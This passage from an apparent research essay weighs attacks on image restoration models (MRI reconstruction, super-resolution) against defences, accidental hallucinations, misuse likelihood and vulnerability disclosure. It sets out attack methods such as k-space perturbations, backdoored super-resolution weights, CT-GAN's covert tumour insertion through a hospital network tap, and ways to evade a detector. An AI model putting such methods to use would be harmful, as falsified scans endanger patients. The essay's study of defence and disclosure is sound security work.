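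In *Beware of Aliases*, Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues (2024) tried to get similar robustness by changing the network's design instead of training it on attacked images. Restoration networks shrink an image internally and enlarge it again, and careless shrinking turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. Their modification, BoA, separates low from high frequencies at each of these steps and learns how much of each to keep. BoA made Restormer almost as robust as adversarial training had, but Restormer's score on unattacked photographs fell by 5 dB, which means its squared error more than tripled.

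Song and colleagues found that adversarial training gave DISCNet almost no protection against PGD. Purification worked better. Their system adds random noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in stages, to recover a clean input. They then fine-tuned DISCNet on purified images.

| Model and task | Defence | Clean PSNR, before → after (dB) | Attacked PSNR, before → after (dB) |
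|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer, deblurring | Adversarial training | 31.99 → 30.25 | 7.59 → 21.58 |
| NAFNet, deblurring | Adversarial training | 32.87 → 29.91 | 5.81 → 12.30 |
| Restormer, deblurring | BoA | 31.99 → 26.99 | 7.59 → 21.00 |
| NAFNet, deblurring | BoA | 32.87 → 29.58 | 5.81 → 13.00 |
| Restormer, denoising | BoA | 40.02 → 39.85 | 25.05 → 25.30 |
| NAFNet, denoising | BoA | 39.97 → 39.64 | 27.97 → 24.59 |
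| DISCNet, under-display camera | Adversarial training | 35.24 → 34.08 | 30.17 → 30.18 |
| DISCNet, under-display camera | Purification and fine-tuning | 35.24 → 34.94 | 30.17 → 32.17 |

The attacked scores for Restormer and NAFNet come from 20 steps of CosPGD, and those for DISCNet from PGD.

Even the best of these results, 21.58 dB, leaves a lot of damage, with the typical pixel still wrong by about 21 grey levels. In denoising, BoA barely helped Restormer and made NAFNet less robust. *Beware of Aliases* plausibly suggests that a design that preserves high frequencies can hurt denoising, which has to remove them, whereas deblurring has to recover them.

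The gains may also be smaller than they look. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained against an attack that often misses the worst perturbations will not resist a stronger attack. The single-step attack used to train Restormer is weak, and the trained network's score kept falling as the test attack grew longer, from 24.49 dB at 5 steps to 21.58 dB at 20. The choice of test attack mattered more than usual for Restormer with BoA, which scored 21.00 dB against CosPGD but 18.86 dB against plain PGD, so the CosPGD score is not its worst case.

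The result for purification is the least certain. Song and colleagues describe no attack computed through the purifier and DISCNet together, which is the first thing Tramèr and colleagues would try. A purifier is also a restoration model, so in a medical scan it might remove a real detail or invent a false one before the main network runs.

All of these experiments used attacks designed to degrade the whole image as much as possible. They don't show that the defences would stop an attacker from inserting one chosen detail, such as a false line in a knee scan, and such a change may hardly affect PSNR.

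More recent work has applied the same kind of training to a problem that involves no attacker. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) perturbs the path along which a scanner samples k-space, and leaves the recorded values alone. For scans that sample along radial lines, it searches for the path error δ that solves

maximise L(θ, u + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

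where u is the intended path, and then trains the network on the result. For scans that sample line by line on a grid, it flips eight entries in the pattern of recorded and skipped lines. The purpose is to keep the network stable under milder faults that scanners really have, such as small timing delays. The perturbations do not imitate any specific malfunction, so the method's value depends on whether practice against the worst case carries over to ordinary faults.

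### From AdvSR to a detector

AdvSR is a rare case in which one attack can be followed to a defence. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues published the attack in February 2026. In September, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, two of whom had worked on the attack, published a detector for it in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026).

The detector looks only at the enlarged picture, so a user doesn't need access to the downstream classifier. It converts the picture to greyscale, computes its spatial frequencies and sorts them into 256 rings, from coarse patterns to the finest detail. For each ring it computes the average power:

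PSD(rₖ) = (1/|Sₖ|) · Σ P(u, v)

Here Sₖ is the set of frequencies in ring k, and P(u, v) is the power at frequency (u, v). XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, then uses the 256 averages to predict whether a clean or an altered model produced the picture.

Reid and colleagues trained and tested the detector on three super-resolution designs, using a refined version of AdvSR and images from five categories. Random guessing would be right half the time.

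| Design tested | Accuracy, trained on the same design | Accuracy, trained on the other two | Accuracy, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 50.0% | 85.6% |
| EDSR | 97.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |

The detector works well on designs it has seen, but its 50% score on SRCNN is a complete failure, because it classified every picture from the altered SRCNN model as clean. Altered EDSR and SwinIR models add power at the highest frequencies, which the detector had learned to recognize, but the altered SRCNN model has less power than the clean one at most of those frequencies. An attacker might therefore escape detection by choosing a design that the defender hasn't trained on.

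Reid and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but it can be estimated from the accuracy, a, and the F1 score, which combines the share of altered pictures the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. If half the test pictures were clean, the detection rate t and the false-alarm rate f are

t = F1 · (1 − a) / (1 − F1) and f = t + 1 − 2a

For the detector trained on all three designs, a and F1 are both 0.934 over the whole test set. This gives a detection rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 7% (between 5% and 8%, allowing for rounding).

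How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. Someone who checked 1,000 clean pictures a day would get about 70 false alarms. But AdvSR alters the model, so a buyer could run 100 test pictures through a model before installing it. The detector would flag about 7 of them if the model were clean and about 93 if it were altered, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Testing more pictures doesn't help if the detector makes the same mistake on every one, as it may with an unfamiliar design. The experiments compared altered models only with clean versions of the same three designs, so they don't show how often the detector would flag pictures from a clean model of another design.

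Reid and colleagues report no adaptive attack. The obvious one would add a term to the AdvSR training loss that penalises any difference between the altered model's spectrum and a clean model's. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues had already named frequency-domain regularisation, a method of this general kind, as a way to make AdvSR stealthier. The added term might defeat the detector, or it might weaken the attack so much that defenders still benefit. Until someone tries it, the detector is unproven against an attacker who has read the paper, though it is useful against the existing attack. Buğday and colleagues likewise feared that a trained detector for their own attack would give "a false sense of security".

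The AdvSR case is evidence that attack research leads to defences, but weaker evidence that publication does. Reid and Duba-Sullivan already had the attack and could have built the detector without publishing the attack. Publication would have made the difference if an outside group had used the paper to build another defence or to break the detector.

### Worst cases and accidents

Most hospitals will never face someone who tampers with k-space data, but every hospital's data contains noise. An attack that also revealed how a model fails by accident would be valuable even where misuse is unlikely.

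Geometry suggests that random noise should rarely match the effect of an attack. Suppose a model is sensitive to perturbations in one direction of its n-dimensional input space. A random perturbation of length η has a typical component of η/√n in that direction. For a 320 by 320 image, n is 102,400 and √n is 320, so random noise would have to be about 320 times as large as the computed perturbation to affect the model equally. This fits the result for *RefSR-Adv*, where random noise degraded the model's output by 0.14 dB and the attack degraded it by more than 10 dB.

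But a model may be sensitive in many directions. With 1,000 harmful directions, the typical component rises to √(1,000/102,400), or about a tenth of the noise. The risk of accidents depends on the number of harmful directions, which an attack that finds only one doesn't reveal.

An early version of *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, harmful perturbations fill whole regions rather than isolated points. A slightly different perturbation therefore also does harm, and random noise has a nonzero probability of landing in such a region. The paper describes these failures as "not rare events", but a nonzero probability can still be far too small to matter in a hospital.

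They also ran a small experiment on an MRI network. They generated 100 patterns of random noise and picked by eye the one that caused the worst artifact, then repeated the test with 20 new patterns and with just one. The network drew a false dark area into the scan. This shows that random noise can cause false detail in at least one network, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens, and the network is old.

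*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that false detail can arise without any perturbation or unlucky noise. The feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced a given measurement y within the permitted noise. Suppose two images in this set, one with a small lesion and one without, differ by a distance D. A model that returns a single image for y must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of the two patients. Training can't remove this error because the scanner didn't record the information needed to tell the two patients apart.

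They prove that a method whose output changes too little when the noise changes will inevitably produce some small false details, where "small" is relative to the size of the feasible set. A very stable model gives the same answer for two patients whose scans differ only slightly, even if one has a lesion and the other doesn't. Adversarial training can therefore make a model harder to attack without reducing these hallucinations, and can even add to them.

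Iagaru and colleagues also provide algorithms that estimate the smallest error any model could achieve on a given measurement and check whether a reconstructed detail is trustworthy. The algorithms need a description of the sensor and a set of realistic images, but no attack and no true image of the patient. The researchers tested them on MRI scans, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. For accidental errors, this is more direct than searching for the worst perturbation.

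Clinical comparisons are even more direct. Deep Resolve Boost, made by Siemens Healthineers, is software that reconstructs images from shortened MRI scans. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* describes a protocol in which a sequence with the software took 2 minutes 37 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 51 seconds for the conventional one. A study of the software quoted by Iagaru and colleagues rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. Some of these artifacts looked like possible signs of disease, but other scans of the same patients confirmed that there were no lesions there.

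Not every artifact is a hallucination, and the study compared shortened scans with standard ones, so the missing data may have contributed to the artifacts as much as the network did. Still, the study provides evidence about a commercial product in ordinary use, obtained by comparing patient scans without an attack.

### Has an attack changed a product?

The strongest evidence that publication helps would be a case where a manufacturer read about an attack and fixed its product. To establish this, someone would first have to reproduce the attack on the product itself. They would then need a dated document, such as a security advisory, release note or regulatory filing, that links a change in the product to the attack. Finally, they would have to test the product before and after the change, preferably with an adaptive attack as well as the original, and show that the attack had become less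 effective.

The research on restoration attacks described so far stops at the first step, since the attackers used research models. The defence papers from 2023 to 2026 also tested research models, and they don't report that any manufacturer adopted their methods. This is only weak evidence that no product has changed, because a company can retrain a model or add a test without announcing it, and an academic paper is unlikely to mention it. Manufacturers could show whether their products have changed by naming the published attacks they test against and reporting the results for each software version.

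## How likely is misuse, and how much would publication add to it?

An attack paper adds to the risk only if someone wants to misuse it, can reach a suitable system and would have done less harm without it. There are no known criminal attacks on restoration models, and most people with the access needed to carry one out could cause similar harm by simpler means. Misuse therefore looks unlikely at present, but publication could do more harm than good if it attracted even a few attackers to a system that nobody can repair.

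### What the access already allows

The MRI attack of Buğday and colleagues requires control of the k-space data, which in a hospital means control of the scanner or the computer that reconstructs its images. Someone with that control could, without any machine learning, delete the finished scans, swap two patients' names, or lock the computer's files and demand a ransom.

Ransomware already does serious damage to hospitals. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* describes an attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center that closed clinics across the state and forced staff to cancel elective procedures. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports a survey of 284 people who buy security products for European hospitals. Only 14% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 72 hours without its electronic records.

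On the road, an outsider usually can't edit the camera's digital picture and has to change the scene. Small perturbations often don't survive being captured by a camera. Slides by Hammel show a picture file altered so that a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 50. When a smartphone photographs the altered picture, the classifier recognises the stop sign again. Larger changes can work. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) describes a "dirty road patch" that misled an automated lane-centring system under a range of real-world conditions. Neither example involves restoration. Someone who can reach the sign or the road surface could also steal the sign or leave an obstacle in the lane.

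The access argument is weakest for altered weights. AdvSR only needs a victim to download the altered model, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. It also has an advantage over hiding malicious code in the model file, which is possible because some formats can run code when a user loads them. A security scanner may find such code, but AdvSR's weights contain none.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Simpler harm with the same access | What the restoration attack adds |
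|---|---|---|---|
| False detail in an MRI scan | The k-space data, plus a copy of the network | Editing, deleting or swapping finished scans | A change that a digital signature on the finished scan would not reveal |
| Perturbed photograph | The digital picture before restoration | Replacing the picture | A change that is hard to see |
| Perturbed reference image | The reference file | Deleting or replacing the file | A valid signature on the low-resolution input |
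| Altered weights | A model that the victim downloads | Malicious code in the model file | No code for a security scanner to find |
| Poisoned training data | About 10% of the training pairs, and the input later | Spoiling the training data | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |

### Tampering with finished scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker who alters CT scans after reconstruction. It is the best evidence of what an intruder could do inside a hospital and whether doctors would notice, although the attack does not target a restoration model.

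With the hospital's permission, the researchers waited one night until cleaners opened the doors of the radiology department. They then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, hand-sized computer, between the CT scanner and the network that carries its images to the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within 10 minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members, which a real intruder could have used in many other ways.

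CT-GAN, the program that alters the scans, uses two neural networks. The researchers trained one to add tumours, using lung nodules 10 to 16 mm across, a size that can indicate cancer, and the other to remove them, using tiny benign nodules. The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre and uses one of the networks to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide the blurring and pastes the cube back. Because the process is automatic, malware could run it on a hospital network that has no internet connection.

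Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans from a public collection. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed tumours from another 30, but didn't tell the radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of the scans with tumours removed. The paper's summary figures for removal are higher, at 94% in one place and 95.8% in another.

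Mirsky and colleagues then warned the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. The attack still usually worked, though the paper's figures again differ. The introduction gives success rates of 60% for added tumours and 87% for removed ones, while the results section gives 70% and 90%.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, automatically pasting real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans, and it did worse. One of the radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, identified all ten but also rejected three genuine scans. CT-GAN's networks therefore gave an attacker an advantage over simple copying, at least when no skilled person was available to edit the scans by hand.

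The study doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed in practice. Nobody altered a patient's scan in the hospital, and three-quarters of the scans in the first test were fakes, which is far from normal working conditions. A hospital doctor might also compare a suspicious scan with an earlier one.

But an intruder who can do this has little reason to attack the reconstruction, because CT-GAN needs neither a copy of the manufacturer's network nor access to raw data. The k-space attack would become more attractive if hospitals protected their finished scans. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, lets a scanner sign each scan digitally so that later changes can be detected, although Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use the feature. If an attacker added a false detail to the data before reconstruction, the scanner would put a valid signature on the false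 image.

Recent reports suggest that hospital imaging systems are still often easy to access. In SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026), a professional security tester describes often finding MRI machines on the same network as the guest Wi-Fi. Yesil's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reports a recall of widely used medical imaging software because of a critical security flaw.

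### Who would profit

Mirsky and colleagues list many possible motives for altering a scan, including murder, sabotaging a rival's research and frightening a political candidate into withdrawing. An attacker could also alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. Insurance fraud has the most obvious payoff, since people could fake an injury in their own scans and claim for it.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued in detail that hospitals and doctors could commit fraud by attacking classifiers, though they did not consider restoration models. American insurers often demand a particular test result before they pay, and the researchers expected them to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses. A clinic could then add a perturbation to a patient's image so that the algorithm found a disease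 and the insurer paid for treatment. The researchers built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and successfully attacked all three with both white-box and black-box methods.

A dishonest clinic could submit a sick patient's picture instead, but this is easier to catch. X-rays and photographs of the retina or skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each picture with the patient's earlier ones or search its files for duplicates. A perturbed picture keeps the patient's identifying features and would pass both checks. Finlayson and colleagues add that a clinic could choose borderline cases, where even specialists disagree, so that a human reviewer would struggle to prove anything was wrong.

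The argument is weaker for restoration because a clinic produces its own images and can perturb the finished version before sending it to the insurer. Attacking the reconstruction would help only if the insurer required raw data or scans signed by the scanner.

Fraudsters also have cheaper methods. Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, explains that a language model can now write the records of a procedure that never happened. In 2025 US prosecutors charged five people over a $703 million scheme against Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. According to CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, the defendants allegedly used AI to fake voice recordings of patients agreeing to receive products.

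Someone who needs a medical image can generate one. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Before the radiologists knew the study's purpose, only 41% of them noticed that ChatGPT had made some of the images. After a warning, they distinguished real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. A generated X-ray might fail an identity check against the patient's earlier images, but making one requires no break-in and almost no skill.

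### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found none that were caused by adversarial perturbations. They then examined a commercial program that detects phishing websites. In July 2022 there were about 9,000 phishing pages that the program could not confidently classify. Most looked unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks that fraudsters have known for decades.

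Their explanation is that an attacker chooses the working method that takes the fewest resources, and relying on expertise can take fewer than computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on what they knew about phishing. The same reasoning applies to a hospital intruder who can delete a scan more easily than perturb it.

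However, the phishing evidence covers only 9,000 pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-computed perturbation could make the detector confidently wrong, and the page would then never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove" their claim yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but relies on their work and adds no new evidence.

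Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. This takes many queries, and outsiders have no way to send them to a hospital scanner. Even against commercial cloud services, which accept queries from the public, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found black-box attacks less effective than research papers had suggested.

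*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarised a workshop whose participants knew of some real attacks on deep learning systems but thought most had happened in research settings. They expected attacks to become more frequent, especially where defeating a model would bring money to a criminal or a strategic advantage to a state. Lists of "real-world" attacks need careful reading, though. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice.

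No known incident up to late 2026 involves an attack on an image restoration model. The closest cases concern medical image archives. According to a report in the South Korean newspaper Asia Today, *군, 115만명 의료정보 담긴 시스템 뚫렸다* (2026), intruders could connect to the archives of six military hospitals in late 2025 through an open network port. The archives held scans and personal details of about 1.15 million people. Investigators had not confirmed a leak. In the United States, Vital Imaging's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) describes a breach, discovered in February 2025, in which intruders removed files from the company's network. Neither source mentions altered scans.

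An altered scan could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Suppose attackers had succeeded once a year on average since 2019, and each success had a 10% chance of becoming public. Over seven years, we would expect 0.7 public cases. If the cases were independent, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The public record therefore makes frequent, conspicuous attacks unlikely, but it can't rule out rare ones that nobody noticed. For the same reason, the lack of any known criminal use of CT-GAN, whose code has been public since 2019, is weak evidence that nobody has misused it.

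### How publication changes the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, provide a framework for judging whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people who can apply a method but couldn't have invented it, a range of ability Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The same two factors matter for defenders, along with how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix is possible, and how easily it can reach everyone affected.

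Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason is that AI can be used to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This applies less to image restoration, where the weakness is in a machine. But an old MRI scanner may be hard to fix, more like a master-key lock that has to be physically replaced than a web browser that can be updated.

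Even without publication, attackers are fairly likely to discover how to attack scanners, vehicles and open models. Buğday and colleagues based their attack on the basic iterative method, a popular way to attack classifiers, and a competent engineer could adapt it to a denoiser in a car or a model from a public repository. AdvSR needed a less obvious idea, so publishing it may have taught attackers more. Defenders can also discover attacks independently, and a scanner manufacturer knows its own network far better than an outsider does.

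Authors sometimes argue that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and ask authors what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse. They also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to what earlier papers revealed. This second exclusion is less convincing, since no policy adopted now can withdraw a paper from 2022.

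The ability to use a published attack varies much more. Hospital insiders are most likely to get access to a scanner's raw data, but few are experts in machine learning, so ready-made code would help them more than it would help a specialist. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders.

Attacks on vehicles must work despite changing light, distance and angle. Finlayson and colleagues contrast this with medical imaging, where standard positions and exposures make attacks easier. Open models are the easiest targets to study because anyone can download one, compute its gradients and run published code against it. Withholding a paper's code is also a weaker barrier to misuse than it was in 2020, because AI coding agents can often turn a description of a method into a working program.

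Defences built into the models have only partly worked so far. Musser and colleagues warn that repairing an AI model may require expensive retraining, may worsen its ordinary performance or may not be feasible. Protection outside the model looks more promising. If a scanner authenticated its raw data, an intruder elsewhere on the network couldn't change the data unnoticed, even if the reconstruction model was fragile. A car could check its camera against another sensor. A repository could require publishers to sign their models, which would show where a model came from but not whether the publisher was honest.

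Defenders can adopt these measures knowing only that the attack is possible, so a general warning might be enough. Publishing the details matters more for defences that engineers must train or test against the attack itself.

Hospitals are probably the slowest to install a fix. Finlayson and colleagues note that most American hospitals in 2013 still used a set of disease codes published in 1978, despite a 1990 revision. Changing disease codes differs from installing a security patch, but Mirsky and colleagues also observe that CT scanners rarely receive software updates. A carmaker that can update its vehicles over the internet could act much faster once it had tested the new software. A repository can delete a bad model within minutes, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

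Publication is therefore most likely to improve security when a manufacturer can update every affected product, as some carmakers can, and least likely to when the affected systems are old scanners or unmaintained open models.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose without publication, attackers make 2 attempts a year on one type of scanner, and half of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 a year. Publication raises attempts to 3 a year, so expected successes rise to 1.5 a year. After T years the manufacturer installs a fix that cuts the success rate to 20%, and expected successes fall to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 a year.

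Publication costs 0.5 extra successes a year until the fix arrives, or 0.5T in total. Afterwards it prevents 0.4 a year. The time needed to repay the early loss, counted from the arrival of the fix, is

0.5T / 0.4 = 1.25T

Publication breaks even 2.5 years after the fix if the fix takes 2 years. If the fix takes 10 years, that period grows to 12.5 years, and the hospital may have replaced the scanner by then.

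If the fix lowers the success rate only to 45%, publication leaves 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 expected successes a year, more than the original 1.0, so the fix never makes up for the attacks that publication adds. With 3 attempts a year, the fix has to push the success rate below one third before publication can reduce successful attacks overall.

The result also depends heavily on how many attempts publication adds, which nobody has measured. If attempts rise only from 2 to 2.2 a year, publication eventually does more good than harm even with the weak fix, since 2.2 × 0.45 = 0.99. But the gain is so small that offsetting the initial loss takes another 10T, compared with about 0.18T with the strong fix.

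The example assumes that defenders would never have built the fix without publication. Suppose instead that a private report would have produced the same strong fix after 5 years, while publication produces it after 2. Publication then causes 1.0 extra successful attacks in the first 2 years and prevents 1.2 in the next 3, a net reduction of 0.2 by the end of year 5. After that, the scanners have the fix either way, but publication still raises attempts from 2 to 3 a year and successes from 0.4 to 0.6. The extra 0.2 successes in year 6 cancel the net reduction.

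The analysis so far counts only deliberate attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also cover unintended harm, and including it could change the answer for restoration. Suppose the same scanners also produce 10 harmful false details a year by accident, and the fix changes that number by 5%, or 0.5 a year. The table gives deliberate attacks and accidents equal weight, and in every row publication still adds 0.5 successful attacks a year until the fix arrives.

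| Effect of the fix | Yearly harm after the fix, compared with no publication | Time after the fix to repay the early loss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate falls to 20%; accidents unchanged | 0.4 lower | 1.25T |
| Success rate falls to 45%; accidents unchanged | 0.35 higher | Never |
| Success rate falls to 20%; 0.5 fewer accidents | 0.9 lower | 0.56T |
| Success rate falls to 45%; 0.5 fewer accidents | 0.15 lower | 3.3T |
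| Success rate falls to 20%; 0.5 more accidents | 0.1 higher | Never |

Accidents could easily matter more than attacks, because there are so many scans. Mirsky and colleagues put the number of MRI scans in the United States in 2016 at about 38 million. If one scan in a million led to harm through a false detail, there would be about 38 cases a year. A fix that prevented 2% of them would prevent about 0.76 a year, which is more than the number of attacks that publication adds in this example. But a fix could also make accidents more common. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a very stable model can produce more false details, so a manufacturer would have to measure accidental errors before and after the change.

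## Who should be told when the flaw belongs to a method and not to one product?

Coordinated disclosure relies on a manufacturer that can receive a report and install a fix. A weakness in a general method, such as a way of training neural networks, has no manufacturer, and products from many companies may share it. Since 2020, security coordinators and researchers have proposed several ways to handle such flaws, mostly for classifiers or language models. The proposals work best when a report concerns an identifiable product or model file. Otherwise, a private report may not reach anyone who can act on it.

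### The 2020 note on gradient descent

In March 2020 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163 about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a classifier. CERT/CC attributed the problem to gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. It called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm", which means that every classifier trained this way has it.

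Such a note would normally list the affected companies, but this one lists none, and CERT/CC notified none, because the note doesn't describe a specific product. The severity score is 0, but every component of the score is blank, so the 0 means nobody rated the flaw. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. Its general advice was to use adversarial training, test models against known attacks and protect the system around the model. It also warned that preprocessing the input doesn't work against an attacker who expects it.

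The formal definition in the note covers only classification. If a classifier f gives the input x the label c, the attacker looks for an input x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ c

A restoration model has no labels, so an equivalent definition would need a threshold D for the error. The attacker would look for an altered measurement y′ that satisfies

‖y − y′‖ < ε and d(F(y), F(y′)) > D

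No single D would suit both photographs and medical scans. The stated cause doesn't fit restoration well either. Darestani and colleagues found that ℓ1 minimisation, which involves no training, was also vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. A note about gradient descent wouldn't cover a scanner that used this classical method.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has a similar gap. It publicly lists the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, whereas a CVE entry identifies a particular flaw, usually in one product. The closest type is CWE-1039. According to GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, it covers products that recognise an input "as a particular concept or category" and fail to handle inputs altered to produce a wrong answer. Cisco reports that version 4.15 of the list updated CWE-1039 as an AI-related weakness, but the wording still concerns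 recognition.

A denoiser or an MRI network produces an image for a person or another model to interpret, and doesn't recognise anything itself. CWE-1039 could arguably cover a whole pipeline in which a downstream model labels the restored image, as in the MIGA attack on denoisers, but not one in which a radiologist reads it.

Companies file product flaws under CWE-1039. Microsoft used it in 2025 for a flaw in Windows Hello, its face and fingerprint login system, that let an attacker pose as someone else. Cisco used it in 2023 for a flaw in Snort, which inspects network traffic. The description of the Snort flaw is about how file transfers are handled and doesn't mention machine learning, so the number of entries under CWE-1039 is a poor guide to the number of attacks on AI.

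### Should a flawed model have a CVE identifier?

Later in 2020, three of the note's four authors helped write *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a thought experiment about giving CVE identifiers to machine learning flaws. The paper considered identifiers both for training algorithms and for individual trained models. Identifiers matter because security scanners look up those that apply to each installed product, and many organisations require their staff to fix every flaw that has one.

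There is a precedent for giving an algorithm a CVE identifier. MD5, which computes digital fingerprints for files, has one because attackers can make two files with the same fingerprint. Under the 2020 CVE rules, a specification that nobody could use securely should have one identifier, shared by every product that relied on it. Nobody knew a secure way to train a network with gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 should have an identifier under a literal reading of the rules.

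Several CERT/CC analysts disagreed and thought the flaw belonged in CWE. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor can take responsibility. Some models never receive input that an attacker can control. A company whose policy requires it to fix every known vulnerability couldn't comply, because the only known remedy was to add protection around the model. The paper makes no final recommendation.

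The severity of a flaw in a method would also be hard to score. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can have almost any use. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker could work remotely, without a password or any action by a user, and could make a car crash, which gave the maximum score of 10.0. They doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that CVSS didn't suit such flaws. A score for "neural MRI reconstruction" would have the same problem, since the worst case for a patient gives little indication of how easily anyone can reach the raw data.

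An identifier for a trained model is more specific than one for gradient descent in general, so the advice attached to it can be more concrete. In the paper's example, a T-shirt pattern hid its wearer from two public person-detection models. Someone responsible for a building could respond by requiring uniforms or installing infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have an open identifier, and researchers might stop sharing their models.

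Neither kind of identifier would solve the problem of whom to notify. No public list shows which products use which algorithms or models, and companies rarely reveal this. An identifier for an open MRI network would let a manufacturer search its own products for that network, but a hospital usually couldn't do the same.

Later statements are generally against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA argues that a model is usually the wrong thing to assign one to, because the vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load it. The CVE programme's AI working group holds a similar view, according to CVE Board minutes. Its draft guidance deals with problems such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead a language model.

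This argument suits a chatbot, which can do little harm until an application gives it access to someone's e-mail. It suits restoration less well, since the restoration model itself draws the false detail. But a scanner's software is still a product with a version number, so an identifier could apply to the version that contains the fragile model. There is a precedent in face recognition software. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID system for unlocking phones, by improving the system's machine learning models.

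Few entries of this kind exist. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. The agents judged about 2,000 of them (1.57%) relevant to AI.

| Type of entry | Share of all entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the software used to build and run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

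Disclosures of attacks on AI itself have increased since 2024. Maugeri sorted the entries by type of attack, not type of model, so the counts don't show how many, if any, concern restoration.

### Telling users as well as vendors

CVD normally keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready, but an AI flaw may never have one. Musser and colleagues report that participants in their workshop discussed at length whether CVD is feasible for such flaws.

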